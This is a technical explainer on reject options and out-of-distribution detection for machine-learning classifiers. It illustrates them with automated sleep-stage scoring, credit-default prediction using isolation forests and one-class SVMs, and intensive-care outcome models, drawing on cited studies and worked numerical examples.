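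Many segments are borderline even for experts. *Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis on Multi-Scored Polysomnographies* (2021) reports that two experts from the same hospital chose the same stage for 84.1% of segments on average. The paper's new classifier agreed with the experts on 82.7% of segments in the same recordings, nearly as often as a second expert did.

That result applies to patients like those in the training data. The researchers used 5,884 recordings from ten medical centres in Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria. They did not exclude patients for any disorder or medication, but they left out infants under one. The average age was 49, with a standard deviation of 16, so the data probably contain few children.

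Baumert, Hartmann and Phan (2023) warn that most databases used to develop sleep scorers contain only adults, which could lead to large errors on children. Children have more slow-wave sleep, and their brain waves have more power in several frequency bands, so a scorer that learned from adults which frequencies go with which stage may misread children's sleep stages. The trade magazine Sleep Review reports that AI systems score about nine in ten adult segments correctly, and can do about as well on children if the training data include children. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Dynamic Machine Learning Approaches for Automated EEG-Based Sleep Staging*, Jager (2025) found that staging worked well for healthy adults and for children who were not critically ill, but notably less well for critically ill children.

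Bechny and colleagues' scorer averaged 71% accuracy on 76 children under six, compared with 81% and 85% on the two test sets that the children came from. They suggest that the special scoring rules for young children caused the drop. If so, a novelty rejector could miss part of the problem, because it compares only the signals, while the rules change the correct label for a given signal.

### Why the sleep scorer gives no warning

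The classifier in *Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis* uses features that a physician can interpret, such as the number of rapid eye movements, background muscle tone and blood oxygen level. It converts each feature value $x$ into a score for each stage $s$, based on $p(x\mid s)/p(x)$. For example, muscle tone at twice the patient's median gets 0.32 for W and 0.05 for R. The score is divided by $p(x)$ because a low score might otherwise mean only that the value is rare in every stage. This helps with staging, but it removes the information about how rare the value is overall, which novelty rejection needs.

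A random forest, a collection of decision trees, then combines 60 of these scores with estimates for the preceding and following segments. Each tree sorts segments into cells by a series of yes-or-no questions and returns the share of each stage among the training segments in the cell. The outermost cells have no outer edge. For example, if a tree puts every segment with muscle tone above some level into a cell where 90% of the training segments were W, a segment with muscle tone ten times higher than any in the training data lands in the same cell and also gets 90% for W. Averaging many trees doesn't help, because they all extend their outer cells this way. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that a random forest's own output supports ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection.

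### A LOF rejector for sleep recordings

In *A reject option for automated sleep stage scoring*, Van der Plas, Meert and Davis (2021) propose a rejector that uses the LOF score to detect observations that deviate substantially from the training set. It works with any sleep scorer, and they say it can also help identify populations missing from the training set. Hendrickx and colleagues, including Van der Plas, classify it in their survey as a separated rejector and say it is used to identify patients who deviate from the training data.

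Rejecting a patient is a different decision from rejecting a single segment. A few scattered segments with high scores may come from a loose electrode or a patient turning over, and a technician can check them individually. A night with high scores throughout suggests that the patient or the equipment is unfamiliar. If the threshold rejects 5% of ordinary segments, an ordinary night of 1,000 segments has about 50 rejections on average, so a night with 400 stands out. The limit on rejections per night has to be set using whole nights kept out of training, because segments from one person resemble each other. The count therefore varies much more between ordinary patients than it would if the segments were independent.

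A laboratory can look for populations missing from the training data by checking what the rejected patients have in common. If most of them are toddlers, or take the same drug, the laboratory knows which recordings to collect for the next training set. Antidepressants, for instance, can suppress rapid eye movements, one of the main signs of R sleep.

When LOF's training points are segments, a single training patient with a rare disorder is enough to make the next such patient look familiar, because one patient supplies more than enough segments to fill the $k=20$ neighbours. Counting at most one neighbour from each training patient would probably reduce this weakness.

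Some disorders also change the order of the stages more than they change the segments themselves. People with narcolepsy often enter R sleep within minutes of falling asleep. Each of these segments may look like ordinary R sleep, so a LOF score computed from single segments would miss the anomaly. The random forest could still make errors because it relies heavily on context. Its estimates for the two neighbouring segments account for 81% of the total feature importance, which measures how much each input contributes to the trees' decisions. A rejector for such patients would need features that describe the whole night, such as the time from falling asleep to the first R segment.

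### Combining novelty and ambiguity rejection

An LOF rejector accepts a familiar-looking segment that is halfway between N2 and N3, so a sleep scorer also needs ambiguity rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two ways to combine them. The simpler is an "or" rule, which withholds the answer if either rejector rejects the segment. If the novelty rejector rejects 5% of ordinary segments and the ambiguity rejector 20%, the combination rejects between 20% and 25%, depending on how many segments both reject.

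The "or" rule doesn't show why the system rejected a segment that is both unfamiliar and close to a boundary. An ordered sequence of rejectors can record a reason:

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\text{reject as novel} & \text{if } s(x)>\tau\\ \text{reject as ambiguous} & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau \text{ and } \max_k P(Y=k\mid x)\le 1-t\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the same thresholds, this sequence withholds the same segments as the "or" rule. Checking novelty first makes sense because the class probabilities mean little for an unfamiliar input. The recorded reason for withholding a segment determines the next step. A physician can choose between two likely stages for an ambiguous segment. If the segment is novel, someone should check the electrodes, consider scoring the whole night by hand, and perhaps add similar patients to the training set.

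Both combinations can only add rejections, which is a problem if the novelty rejector already rejects too many inputs. In *A novel reject option applied to sleep stage scoring*, Van der Plas, Meert and colleagues (2023) found that standard rejection can be systematically too cautious, withholding predictions that would have been right. Their rejector uses both the distribution of the data and the model's predictions.

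An invented example shows how using the scorer's confidence as well as LOF can help. Suppose LOF flags 200 segments. The scorer is confident about 150 of them and gets 135 right, and it is unsure about the other 50 and gets 20 right. Rejecting all 200 prevents 45 errors but withholds 155 correct answers. Rejecting only the 50 it is unsure about prevents 30 errors and withholds 20 correct answers. Preventing the other 15 errors would mean withholding another 135 correct answers. This approach works only if confidence still separates right from wrong answers on segments this unfamiliar, which the laboratory has to check on held-out patients.

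Rejectors that use only confidence also withhold many correct answers. In *DeepSleepNet-Lite*, Fiorillo, Favaro and Faraci (2021) withheld the predictions with the lowest top-class probability. On one public dataset, accuracy was 84.0% on all segments, 86.1% on those they kept and 44.7% on those they rejected. These figures imply that they rejected about 5% of segments. For every 1,000 segments, they withheld roughly 28 errors and 23 correct answers, and about 130 errors remained among the predictions they kept.

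Rejection can also raise overall accuracy while worsening performance on one sleep stage. When Fiorillo and colleagues rejected segments by the variance of the class probabilities instead, overall accuracy rose to 85.7%, but the F1 score for stage N1 fell from 44.4% to 39.6% on the kept segments. This score combines the share of N1 segments found with the share of N1 labels that are correct.

### What confidence-based review sends to the physician

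Sleep researchers were rejecting low-confidence segments well before the LOF work. *Sleep versus wake classification from heart rate variability using computational intelligence* (Lewicke et al., 2008) improved accuracy about 8% by rejecting unreliable segments. More recent systems rank or group doubtful segments so a physician can correct them.

*Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis* smooths the random forest's class probabilities over neighbouring segments, then removes any stage that is less than a third as likely as another. If a segment has 60% for N2, 30% for N3 and 10% for N1, N1 is removed and the physician chooses between N2 and N3. In a night of 1,000 segments, about 682 end up with one stage, 273 with two and 43 with three or more. The physician accepts the single-stage segments without checking and scores those with three or more stages by hand.

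Reviewing the 273 segments with two stages takes much less work than checking each one, because many lie in a gradual transition, for example from N2 to N3, where the physician only has to find the point of change. In a run of 15 doubtful segments, the physician can find that point in four checks by starting with the middle segment and repeatedly halving the remaining stretch. Offering two stages also preserves information that a plain rejection would discard. Where the experts were certain and the model offered two stages, its top choice was right 71.9% of the time, and one of the two was right 95.0% of the time.

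Bechny and colleagues tested confidence-based review on a larger scale. They trained an existing neural network, U-Sleep, on 19,578 public recordings and then on recordings from the University Hospital of Bern. A smaller network estimates how much probability U-Sleep gave to the stage that the physician would choose. It is a dependent rejector because its inputs include U-Sleep's class probabilities and internal features. In the test set scored by many physicians, the smaller network gave a wrong prediction lower confidence than a right one 85.7% of the time, compared with 76.5% for U-Sleep's largest class probability.

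They also tested two "out-of-domain" sets of almost 2,000 recordings each. Both sets came from the same hospital, but each was scored by one senior physician whose work was not in the training data. The test therefore shows whether the method adapts to a new scorer's habits. It is weak evidence of how the method would handle patients from a new hospital or from a population missing from the training data, and there is no reason to expect a LOF rejector to flag these recordings.

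Bechny and colleagues simulated the review by taking the segments with the lowest confidence and replacing each wrong prediction with the stage the physician had originally chosen. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement. Kappa between human scorers is around 76%.

| Target kappa | Reviewed, many physicians | Reviewed, first new physician | Reviewed, second new physician |
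|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.6% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| 85% | 15.7% | 9.1% | 17.3% |
| 90% | 25.6% | 18.8% | 29.0% |
| 95% | 41.5% | 32.9% | 44.0% |

Bechny and colleagues note that an earlier system, described in *Confidence-Based Framework Using Deep Learning for Automated Sleep Stage Scoring* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2021), needed about 35% of segments reviewed to reach a kappa of 90%, though on different patients.

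It is less clear how long such a review takes. If the time is proportional to the number of segments and a full night takes two hours, reviewing 18.8% to 29.0% of the segments takes 23 to 35 minutes. *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) suggests that it could be much faster. Sixteen sleep technologists scored segments with machine recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and averaged 2.0 seconds per segment after the researchers removed outliers. At that speed, the same review of an eight-hour night takes six to nine minutes. It would probably take longer in practice, since a reviewer who jumps between scattered segments also has to look at their neighbours.

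If a novelty rejector screens whole nights and rejects one patient in 20, a physician can score that patient's night from scratch. This takes up to two hours, or at most six minutes per patient averaged over all 20. The physician doesn't review the other 19 patients, so any errors in their ordinary borderline segments remain, and the rejector can't replace confidence-based review.

The scorer's own confidence might also partly serve as a novelty rejector. In the recordings scored by the new physicians, the scorer's average confidence on a patient correlated with its accuracy on that patient, at between 0.58 and 0.81 depending on the diagnosis. For the children under six, the correlation was 0.62. *Sleep Analysis Using Longitudinal Ear-EEG Recordings* (Banluesombatkul, Strøm and colleagues, 2025) uses U-Sleep's confidence to find whole nights of poor quality in recordings from sensors worn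 in the ear. Neither result shows that confidence falls for a group entirely absent from training. The children under six were not such a group, because the Bern training data included patients as young as two.

All of these systems rely on the physician being able to score recordings that the machine can't. Heremans, Van den Bulcke and colleagues tested this in *Automated remote sleep monitoring needs uncertainty quantification* (2024), with elderly patients who wore a portable device. Handling uncertainty within the automated system raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.2%, but review by sleep specialists without specific training in such recordings was ineffective. Reinke, van der Heide and colleagues note in *Inter-rater disagreement in manual scoring of intensive care unit sleep data* (2025) that researchers have questioned whether the standard scoring rules apply to critically ill patients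 at all. If a rejector correctly flags such a patient's recording, the physician may still have no agreed way to determine the correct sleep stages.

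## Credit decisions: isolation forests and one-class boundaries

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. A model that estimates the probability of default therefore learns only from accepted applicants, but it has to score everyone who applies. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) treats this as a missing-data problem, since nobody observes whether the declined applicants would have repaid. The declined applicants also differ systematically from the accepted ones, because the lender chose between them using the same kind of information the model uses.

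Coenen, Abdullah and Guns (2020), in *Probability of default estimation, with a reject option*, let the model withhold its estimate. Coenen's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Methods with a Reject Option for Spot Factoring and Beyond*, applies the idea to spot factoring, where a business sells a single unpaid invoice to a finance company for immediate cash. The finance company's model has no data on what happened to the invoices the company turned down, which limits the model's use on new ones. The thesis proposes making no prediction for cases unlike the training data and compares four classifiers on both novelty and ambiguity rejection.

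Hendrickx and colleagues classify the novelty rejector of Coenen and colleagues as separated. The rejector is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a single boundary around all the training data. The alternative is to draw one boundary per class, here "repaid" and "defaulted". An applicant inside both boundaries is ambiguous, and one outside both is novel. Hanczar and Sebag, in *Combination of One-Class Support Vector Machines for Classification with Reject Option*, combine one-class machines to reject both ambiguous and novel inputs. Coenen does the same in the last part of the thesis, using a separate density model for each class.

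Other credit researchers use an anomaly detector to decide which declined applicants can safely join the training data. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses an isolation forest trained on the accepted applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* uses the same filter and drops the declined applicants least similar to the accepted ones, because predictions about them are less reliable. The 2019 method then assigns presumed outcomes to some of the remaining applicants, with extra defaults because declined applicants probably default more often. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) tested several such methods on two large credit datasets and found that better results on measures designed for this task generally came with worse ranking of borrowers.

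### How an isolation forest scores an applicant

An isolation forest is a collection of decision trees, each built from a random sample of the training data. To build a tree, the algorithm picks a random feature, such as income, and a random value between the lowest and highest incomes in the sample. It splits the sample at that value and repeats the process on each part until every applicant is alone in a leaf.

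Unusual applicants tend to end up alone sooner. An illustration in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows an ordinary point that takes twelve splits to isolate and an anomaly that takes four. A new applicant follows the existing splits down each tree to a leaf, and the number of splits on the way is the path length. If $\bar h(x)$ is the average path length over all trees and $n$ is the sample size per tree, the anomaly score is

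$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\right)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}.$$

The constant $c(n)$ is the average path length in a random binary tree with $n$ leaves, so an applicant with an average path of that length scores 0.5. Shorter paths bring the score closer to 1. A score well below 0.5 means that the applicant is almost certainly normal, according to *Autoencoders for strategic decision support* (2020). With samples of 256, $c(n)$ is about 10.2, so an average path length of 12 gives a score of 0.44, and an average of 4 gives 0.76.

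An isolation forest doesn't compute distances, so it doesn't need euros and years on a common scale. It also doesn't have to keep the training data after building the trees.

### How a one-class machine draws its boundary

A one-class support vector machine scores an applicant by similarity to selected training applicants. The usual measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, $K(x,x_i)=e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}$, which is 1 for identical applicants and falls towards 0 with distance. A larger $\gamma$ makes it fall faster. With higher scores meaning more unusual, the anomaly score is

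$$s(x)=\rho-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i K(x,x_i).$$

Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ that minimise $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(x_i,x_j)$. The weights must add up to 1, with each between 0 and $1/(\nu n)$. Weighting applicants who resemble one another makes the sum larger, so training shifts weight to the edge of the data, and most applicants in the interior get a weight of zero. The constant $\rho$ is the weighted similarity at the boundary, where the score is 0.

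The user sets $\nu$, which limits the fraction of training applicants that can fall outside the boundary. Each applicant outside it has the maximum weight of $1/(\nu n)$, and the weights add up to 1, so at most $\nu n$ of the $n$ training applicants can fall outside. With 1,000 accepted applicants and $\nu=0.1$, the boundary excludes at most 100. A higher $\nu$ gives a tighter boundary and more rejections.

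A very large $\gamma$ can also leave the boundary enclosing only small regions around individual training applicants, so that the machine rejects many ordinary new applicants.

### Scores beyond the training range

Suppose an isolation forest is trained on eleven values of one feature, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and then scores two new inputs, 2 and 200. Every split falls between 0 and 1, so both inputs land in the same leaf as the training value 1.0 in every tree, and all three get the same score.

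The table compares the three detectors. The forest uses all eleven values in every tree, LOF uses $k=2$, and the one-class machine uses $\gamma=1$ and $\nu=0.1$. With these settings, the machine splits the weight equally between 0 and 1.0.

| Input | Isolation forest | LOF | One-class machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training value) | 0.46 | 1.0 | -0.09 |
| 1.0 (largest training value) | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0 |
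| 2 | 0.60 | 7.0 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 1,327 | 0.68 |

The LOF score keeps growing because it divides by a density that keeps falling. The one-class machine's score levels off at $\rho$, here 0.68, once the input's similarity to every training value is practically zero, so inputs of 5 and 200 get the same score. This doesn't harm the decision to accept or reject, because $\rho$ is well above the score of any training value.

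Hendrickx and colleagues state that a novelty rejector must therefore be able to score new inputs above every training point. The isolation forest in the example can't do this, so a threshold above 0.60 rejects nothing, and a threshold low enough to reject 2 and 200 also rejects the training values at the ends of the range.

With several features the failure is less absolute, because an applicant who is extreme in several ways can land in short branches in more trees than any training applicant does, and so get a higher score. But scores still have a ceiling. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) found that the standard forest's average score soon becomes constant outside the training data, so all points farther out get the same score. The extended version cuts the data at random angles, which makes its scores more consistent. With a single feature there are no angles to vary, so the extended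 version is identical to the standard one and has the same problem.

A threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary applicants already rejects a few training applicants. If the largest training values are rare and isolated, it also rejects everything beyond them. The forest fails badly when the most extreme training applicants look ordinary, which is likely in credit because the lender's own rules cut off the data.

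Suppose a lender accepts only people who earn at least €20,000, and the two lowest incomes in a tree's sample are €20,000 and €20,100 and the highest is €200,000. Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Forest*, show that the chance of a split isolating the most extreme value is the gap to the next value divided by the whole range. For a first split on income, that is 100/180,000, or about 1 in 1,800. A new applicant who earns €5,000 has the same chance of being isolated, so the forest may well treat that person as a typical low earner.

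The problem is worse when a feature never varies in the training data. If the lender has never accepted anyone with a current bankruptcy, the forest cannot split on that feature, so an applicant in bankruptcy gets the same score as an otherwise identical solvent applicant. Declined applicants often fall outside the accepted range in these ways, so the filters that add them to the training data have the same weakness.

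An isolation forest can also miss unusual combinations of feature values. In *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario*, Ulrich, Krňávek and colleagues (2025) built a forest on twelve points in two groups, one at the upper left of the plane and one at the lower right. They scored a point at the lower left, far from both groups. The probabilities they calculated give it an average path length of about 4.3, near the middle of the training points' range of 3.3 to 4.9.

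This problem arises when an isolation forest is used for novelty detection, one of the uses described in the documentation for MathWorks' *IsolationForest*. It does not arise in outlier detection, the forest's original task, because the training data then includes every outlier.

### Repairing the isolation forest

According to Hendrickx and colleagues, an isolation forest can serve as a novelty rejector only if the training set contains outliers or someone refits the forest. Real outliers are scarce in credit, and they help only with new applicants who are extreme in the same way. Artificial outliers are risky because their position determines what the forest can detect. If an engineer adds the value 300 to the eleven training values, the first split almost always falls between 1 and 300. It groups an input of 200 with the outlier about two times in three, but an input of 2 only once in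 300. An input of 2 therefore still scores about the same as 1.0. Adding many outliers in one place can backfire, since the trees then need more splits to separate them from one another.

Refitting adds each new applicant to the training data and builds a new forest. In the example, an input of 2 then scores 0.76 and an input of 200 scores 0.85, both clearly above the scores of the training values. The new applicant has to be in every tree's sample. If a lender has 10,000 past applicants and draws 256 at random for each tree, the new one would otherwise appear in fewer than 3% of the trees. To set a threshold, the lender would also have to score each held-out applicant this way. Adding a batch at once takes less computation, but similar novel applicants in the batch then make one another look normal, as they do with LOF.

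Another remedy changes where the trees split. Ulrich and colleagues adapt half-space trees, which start from a preset range for each feature and always split the current range in the middle. The preset range can extend far beyond the training data. With a range of 0 to 1,000, halving isolates 200 after three splits and 2 after nine, while the training value 1.0 takes ten. In their own example, the point at the lower left has an average path length of 3, compared with 6 to 9.7 for the training points.

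But someone has to choose those ranges, and an applicant outside them has no proper place in the tree. The simplest policy is to reject such applicants outright. Making the ranges very wide doesn't solve this, because the trees then use up many splits before they begin to divide the training data.

The Anomaly Detection Forest of Sternby and colleagues sets its ranges from the data. Each tree first divides its sample into small groups, splitting near the middle so that it rarely isolates a single training point. Once a group holds no more than 10% of the sample, the algorithm places further splits outside the group's values. One side of each of these splits contains none of the sample, and a new input that lands there gets a short path and a high score. Inputs farther from the group are more likely to be caught. The method can also split on a yes-or-no feature that never varies in the training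 data, such as the bankruptcy record.

By default, the outer splits reach only about one standard deviation past the training range. In the example with values from 0 to 1, they stop at about 1.3, so inputs of 2 and 200 still get the same score. But that score is higher than the one for 1.0, which is enough to meet the requirement.

Sternby and colleagues compared their forest with the standard one on 14 public datasets, after removing all anomalies from the training data. Their forest did better on most of them. On heart-rate recordings of unborn babies, for example, it raised AUROC from 88.8% to 99.8%. They also measured average precision, which summarises the share of real anomalies among the flagged inputs as the threshold varies. On email-traffic records, of which about one in 10,000 was an anomaly, the standard forest had the higher AUROC (89.1% against 84.9%). But the new forest had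 an average precision of 12.0%, compared with only 0.2% for the standard one, because it ranked some of the anomalies much nearer the top.

The new forest raises the scores of anomalies that clearly differ from the training data but lowers the scores of those that resemble it. The new forest also takes slightly longer to train, and the user must choose how small the groups should be and how far the outer splits should reach. On a set of diabetes records, it did worse than the standard forest, with an AUROC of 64.5% compared with 72.2%.

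The new forest also did worse than the standard forest on a breast-cancer dataset, with 95.3% against 99.5%. The training data included a few ordinary cases with extreme values, which widened the range that the new forest treated as normal. The standard forest did well because those same cases had created short branches for the real anomalies to fall into. A lender could have the same problem with the new forest if it has accepted a few very unusual applicants.

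## Intensive-care patients outside the training population

Hospitals use prediction models in intensive care to estimate, for example, whether a patient will die during the stay or return soon after leaving the unit. The models are trained on past patients who met certain criteria, such as being an adult and staying at least 48 hours, and later patients may not resemble them. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) give the example of COVID-19. A model trained before the pandemic might have had no patients with that combination of symptoms in its training data, so its predictions for them should be less certain. Ulmer and colleagues tested whether a neural network's own uncertainty would reveal unfamiliar patients. In most tests it did not, and when they corrupted a measurement, most of the networks became more confident.

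### Why confidence can grow away from the data

A neural network calculates its class scores from many simple units. The most common type, the ReLU unit, returns a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a kink. In a network of these units, if one feature keeps increasing while the others stay the same, each class score passes through a finite number of kinks and then follows a straight line.

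Suppose that for heart rates $x$ above 130, with everything else fixed, a network's score for "will die" minus its score for "will survive" is $0.02x-3$. The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, then gives

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.02x-3)}}.$$

At a heart rate of 150, the gap between the scores is 0 and the predicted probability of death is 50%, so an ambiguity rejector would withhold the answer. If someone types an extra zero, making the heart rate 1,500, the gap is 27 and the probability is within about two parts in a trillion of 1. A random forest's confidence would stay at the level of its outermost cell, but this network's confidence keeps rising as the heart rate increases.

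Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks normally behave this way. For almost any input, multiplying all its features by ever larger numbers pushes the probability of one class towards 1. Their proof assumes that no two class scores have exactly the same slopes, and they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this assumption. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent this behaviour. With a constant of 2, the prediction for the mistyped heart rate still has a probability above 99.999%.

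Some classifiers avoid this problem. If the class scores are sums of Gaussian kernels, like those in a one-class support vector machine, they all shrink to zero far from the data and the classes become equally probable. The proof for ReLU networks also requires unbounded features. It doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1, but it can apply to laboratory values, because a mistyped value can be any size.

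*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the argument to a single feature that grows while the others stay fixed, and to methods that combine several networks. As the feature grows, each network's probabilities and the usual measures of the networks' combined uncertainty settle at fixed values. If two networks both settle at 100% for death, the pair looks certain, but if one settles at 100% and the other at 0%, their disagreement shows that something is wrong. Which of these happens depends on the trained networks, and moving the input still farther away doesn't change it. The theorem has exceptions, for instance when the feature has no effect on one of the class scores, and it doesn't cover categorical features such as diagnosis.

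### A single corrupted measurement

Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient and checked whether the altered records got higher anomaly scores than the originals. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the test with factors up to 1,000 and many more detectors. A medical informatics journal published their benchmark in 2025.

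One of the two datasets, eICU, comes from many hospitals in the United States and had 54,826 patients after filtering. The predictor uses the first 48 hours of data to estimate whether a patient will die in hospital. Each record contains six statistics for each of seven time windows for 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH. This gives 588 features, plus a few fixed ones such as age.

Seven of the detectors, including LOF, model only the inputs and can work as separated rejectors. The other 17 depend on the mortality classifier. The simplest of these uses the classifier's largest class probability, the *maximum softmax probability*, and treats low values as unusual. The table shows how well four scores separated altered eICU records from the originals. An *autoencoder* compresses each record into a few numbers, tries to reconstruct the record from them, and uses the reconstruction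 error as its anomaly score.

| Anomaly score | AUROC, feature × 10 | AUROC, feature × 100 | AUROC, feature × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 84.4% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Autoencoder | 80.5% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Low softmax confidence, plain network | 40.5% | 27.1% | 14.2% |
| Low softmax confidence, transformer | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% |

As the error in a record grew, LOF detected it better, while the plain network's confidence became a worse way to detect it. At a factor of 1,000, the network was more confident about the altered record than a randomly chosen original one about 86% of the time. An engineer who screened records by this confidence would pass corrupted ones to the doctor along with the network's most confident predictions.

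LOF can detect a change in one of almost 600 features because many of them are closely related. A patient's mean heart rate over 48 hours, for example, is usually close to the mean over the last 24, so multiplying only one of these means produces a record unlike any in the training data. A large departure on one of 1,000 independent features, by contrast, barely moves the score.

LOF's AUROC levels off at about 90%, probably because multiplication leaves some records unchanged. For example, the standard deviation of a single measurement is 0, and it stays 0 when multiplied by 1,000. A detector would get an AUROC of 90.5% if it ranked 81% of the altered records above every original and did no better than chance on the other 19%.

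The transformer, whose attention mechanism relates the features to one another, largely avoided the reversal. But in a toy example with two features, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that its confidence fell as inputs moved away from the data in some directions and rose in others.

Two of the uncertainty methods in Ulmer and colleagues' earlier test also resisted the reversal, but both predicted deaths less well. An *anchored ensemble*, whose training keeps its networks different from one another, ranked a patient who died above one who survived 83.2% of the time on eICU, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary ensemble. The other method, a Bayesian network, did so 61.1% of the time, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it detected altered records because it had fitted the training data poorly.

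### Other hospitals and other groups of patients

For a far-OOD test more realistic than multiplying a feature, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on one dataset and used the patients of another as the OOD group. The second dataset, MIMIC-IV, comes from a single Boston hospital and had 18,180 patients after filtering. For near-OOD tests, they split one dataset by a characteristic such as age, trained on one part and treated the rest as OOD.

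The table below adds a *normalizing flow*, which learns a reversible transformation from the training data to a normal distribution and can then calculate a density for any input. The last column is the maximum softmax probability of the plain network.

| Training patients | OOD patients | LOF | Autoencoder | Flow | Low softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 51.2% |
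| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 99.2% | 99.8% | 87.4% | 13.4% |
| MIMIC-IV, heart and vascular unit | Other units | 73.5% | 79.4% | 31.8% | 66.0% |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | 70 or younger | 55.3% | 56.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| eICU, white | Other ethnicities | 56.0% | 55.1% | 61.1% | 47.1% |
| eICU, over 70 | 70 or younger | 49.5% | 50.0% | 49.7% | 46.3% |

LOF detected patients from the other dataset almost perfectly but did no better than chance on eICU's age groups. Several dependent detectors showed the same contrast. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance computed on a residual network's internal features, scored 96.9% and 99.7% on the two far-OOD tests but between 51.6% and 74.0% on the four near-OOD tests in the table.

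The plain network's confidence did better on one near-OOD group, patients from other hospital units (66.0%), than on far-OOD patients from eICU (13.4%). One would expect this from straight-line extrapolation, because a patient near the training data may fall close to a boundary between classes and get low confidence, while a distant patient usually falls far from any boundary.

The ranking of the detectors also changed from test to test. After training on eICU, the flow recognized MIMIC-IV patients perfectly. But after training on the heart and vascular unit, it usually scored patients from other units as *more* typical than held-out patients from that unit. An engineer who chose the flow for its perfect score could end up with a rejector that turns away familiar patients more often than unfamiliar ones.

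The high far-OOD scores may overstate how well these detectors recognize medically unusual patients. One of the six statistics is the number of observations in each time window. If nurses at one hospital record blood pressure every 15 minutes and nurses at another record it every hour, a detector can separate the two hospitals by their record-keeping alone. Ulmer and colleagues plotted eICU together with MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston data, and found little overlap.

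Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients in the near-OOD groups may overlap too much with the training population. A 65-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same infection can have very similar heart rates and blood values. They also point to the variety of hospitals in eICU, which makes a wide range of patients look ordinary.

Newer detectors have not changed this result. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tests a detector based on a different type of neural network on the same eICU age groups. At a 95% true-positive rate, the detector's false-positive rate was 97.3%, while random guessing would give 95%. The best of the 17 older detectors it was compared with had a rate of 94.3%.

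### Choosing a detector for one hospital

Since results vary so much between datasets, a hospital has to test detectors on its own patients. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this, using data from Amsterdam University Medical Center. The task is to predict whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge, which happened in 4.9% of cases. Doctors would use the predictor when considering a discharge, so its training data cover only each patient's last day in intensive care.

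Every clinical dataset has rules about whom to leave out, so OOD patients for a test are fairly easy to find. Zadorozhny and colleagues used the patients those rules excluded. Some were still days away from discharge, had died in the unit or had moved to another hospital. Others were on a ventilator, a blood-filtering machine or strong drugs to support the heart and blood pressure. If the excluded group is too small, a hospital can withhold patients with a certain disease from training and test on them.

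They compared six detectors:

- LOF with $k=5$, which is below the usual recommendation of 10 to 20
- an autoencoder
- a variational autoencoder, which encodes each record as a probability distribution
- probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), which fits a normal distribution along a few main directions of variation
- a normalizing flow
- deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

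Patients further from discharge should look less like patients on their last day. For every detector except DUE, AUROC rose with the number of days remaining, and the flow was nearly perfect at four to five days. Its AUROC was also 97% to 98% on patients receiving heart and blood-pressure drugs. These groups are near-OOD too, but they were much easier to detect than an age group. This may be because treatment and severity of illness show up directly in the measurements. Most detectors also gave higher scores to patients on a ventilator. No feature recorded ventilation directly, although tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, is a strong clue.

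For COVID-19, the researchers used 130 confirmed and 140 suspected cases from the same unit. The autoencoder, the variational autoencoder and PPCA had AUROCs above 70% on the confirmed cases, and the flow exceeded 90% on both groups. Some of the suspected patients presumably did not have the disease, so the flow may have responded to severe breathing problems in general, or to differences in how the COVID-19 data were collected. This matters little for a rejector if the classifier's predictions for such patients are unreliable, but it makes the flow's high AUROCs weak evidence that it can recognize a new disease.

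The flow and the variational autoencoder were the most consistent overall. The flow did poorly on patients who had died and had an autopsy, perhaps because more than half of the features in that test were categorical, which flows handle badly. But there were only four such patients.

Zadorozhny and colleagues also warn that a detector may flag patients from a rare class. Among 1,000 discharged patients, about 49 will die or return within a week. A detector set to reject 5% of ordinary patients would withhold predictions for about 50 of the 1,000. If the patients who get worse after discharge tend to have unusual measurements, they could make up a large part of those 50, and the system would give no prediction for many of the patients it is meant to find. A hospital should check the detector's scores for the rare class separately.

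### Explaining a rejection

A doctor who gets no prediction for a patient will want to know why. If the reason is an impossible body weight, someone can correct the entry and run the model again. If it's a rare combination of real measurements, the doctor has to decide without the model.

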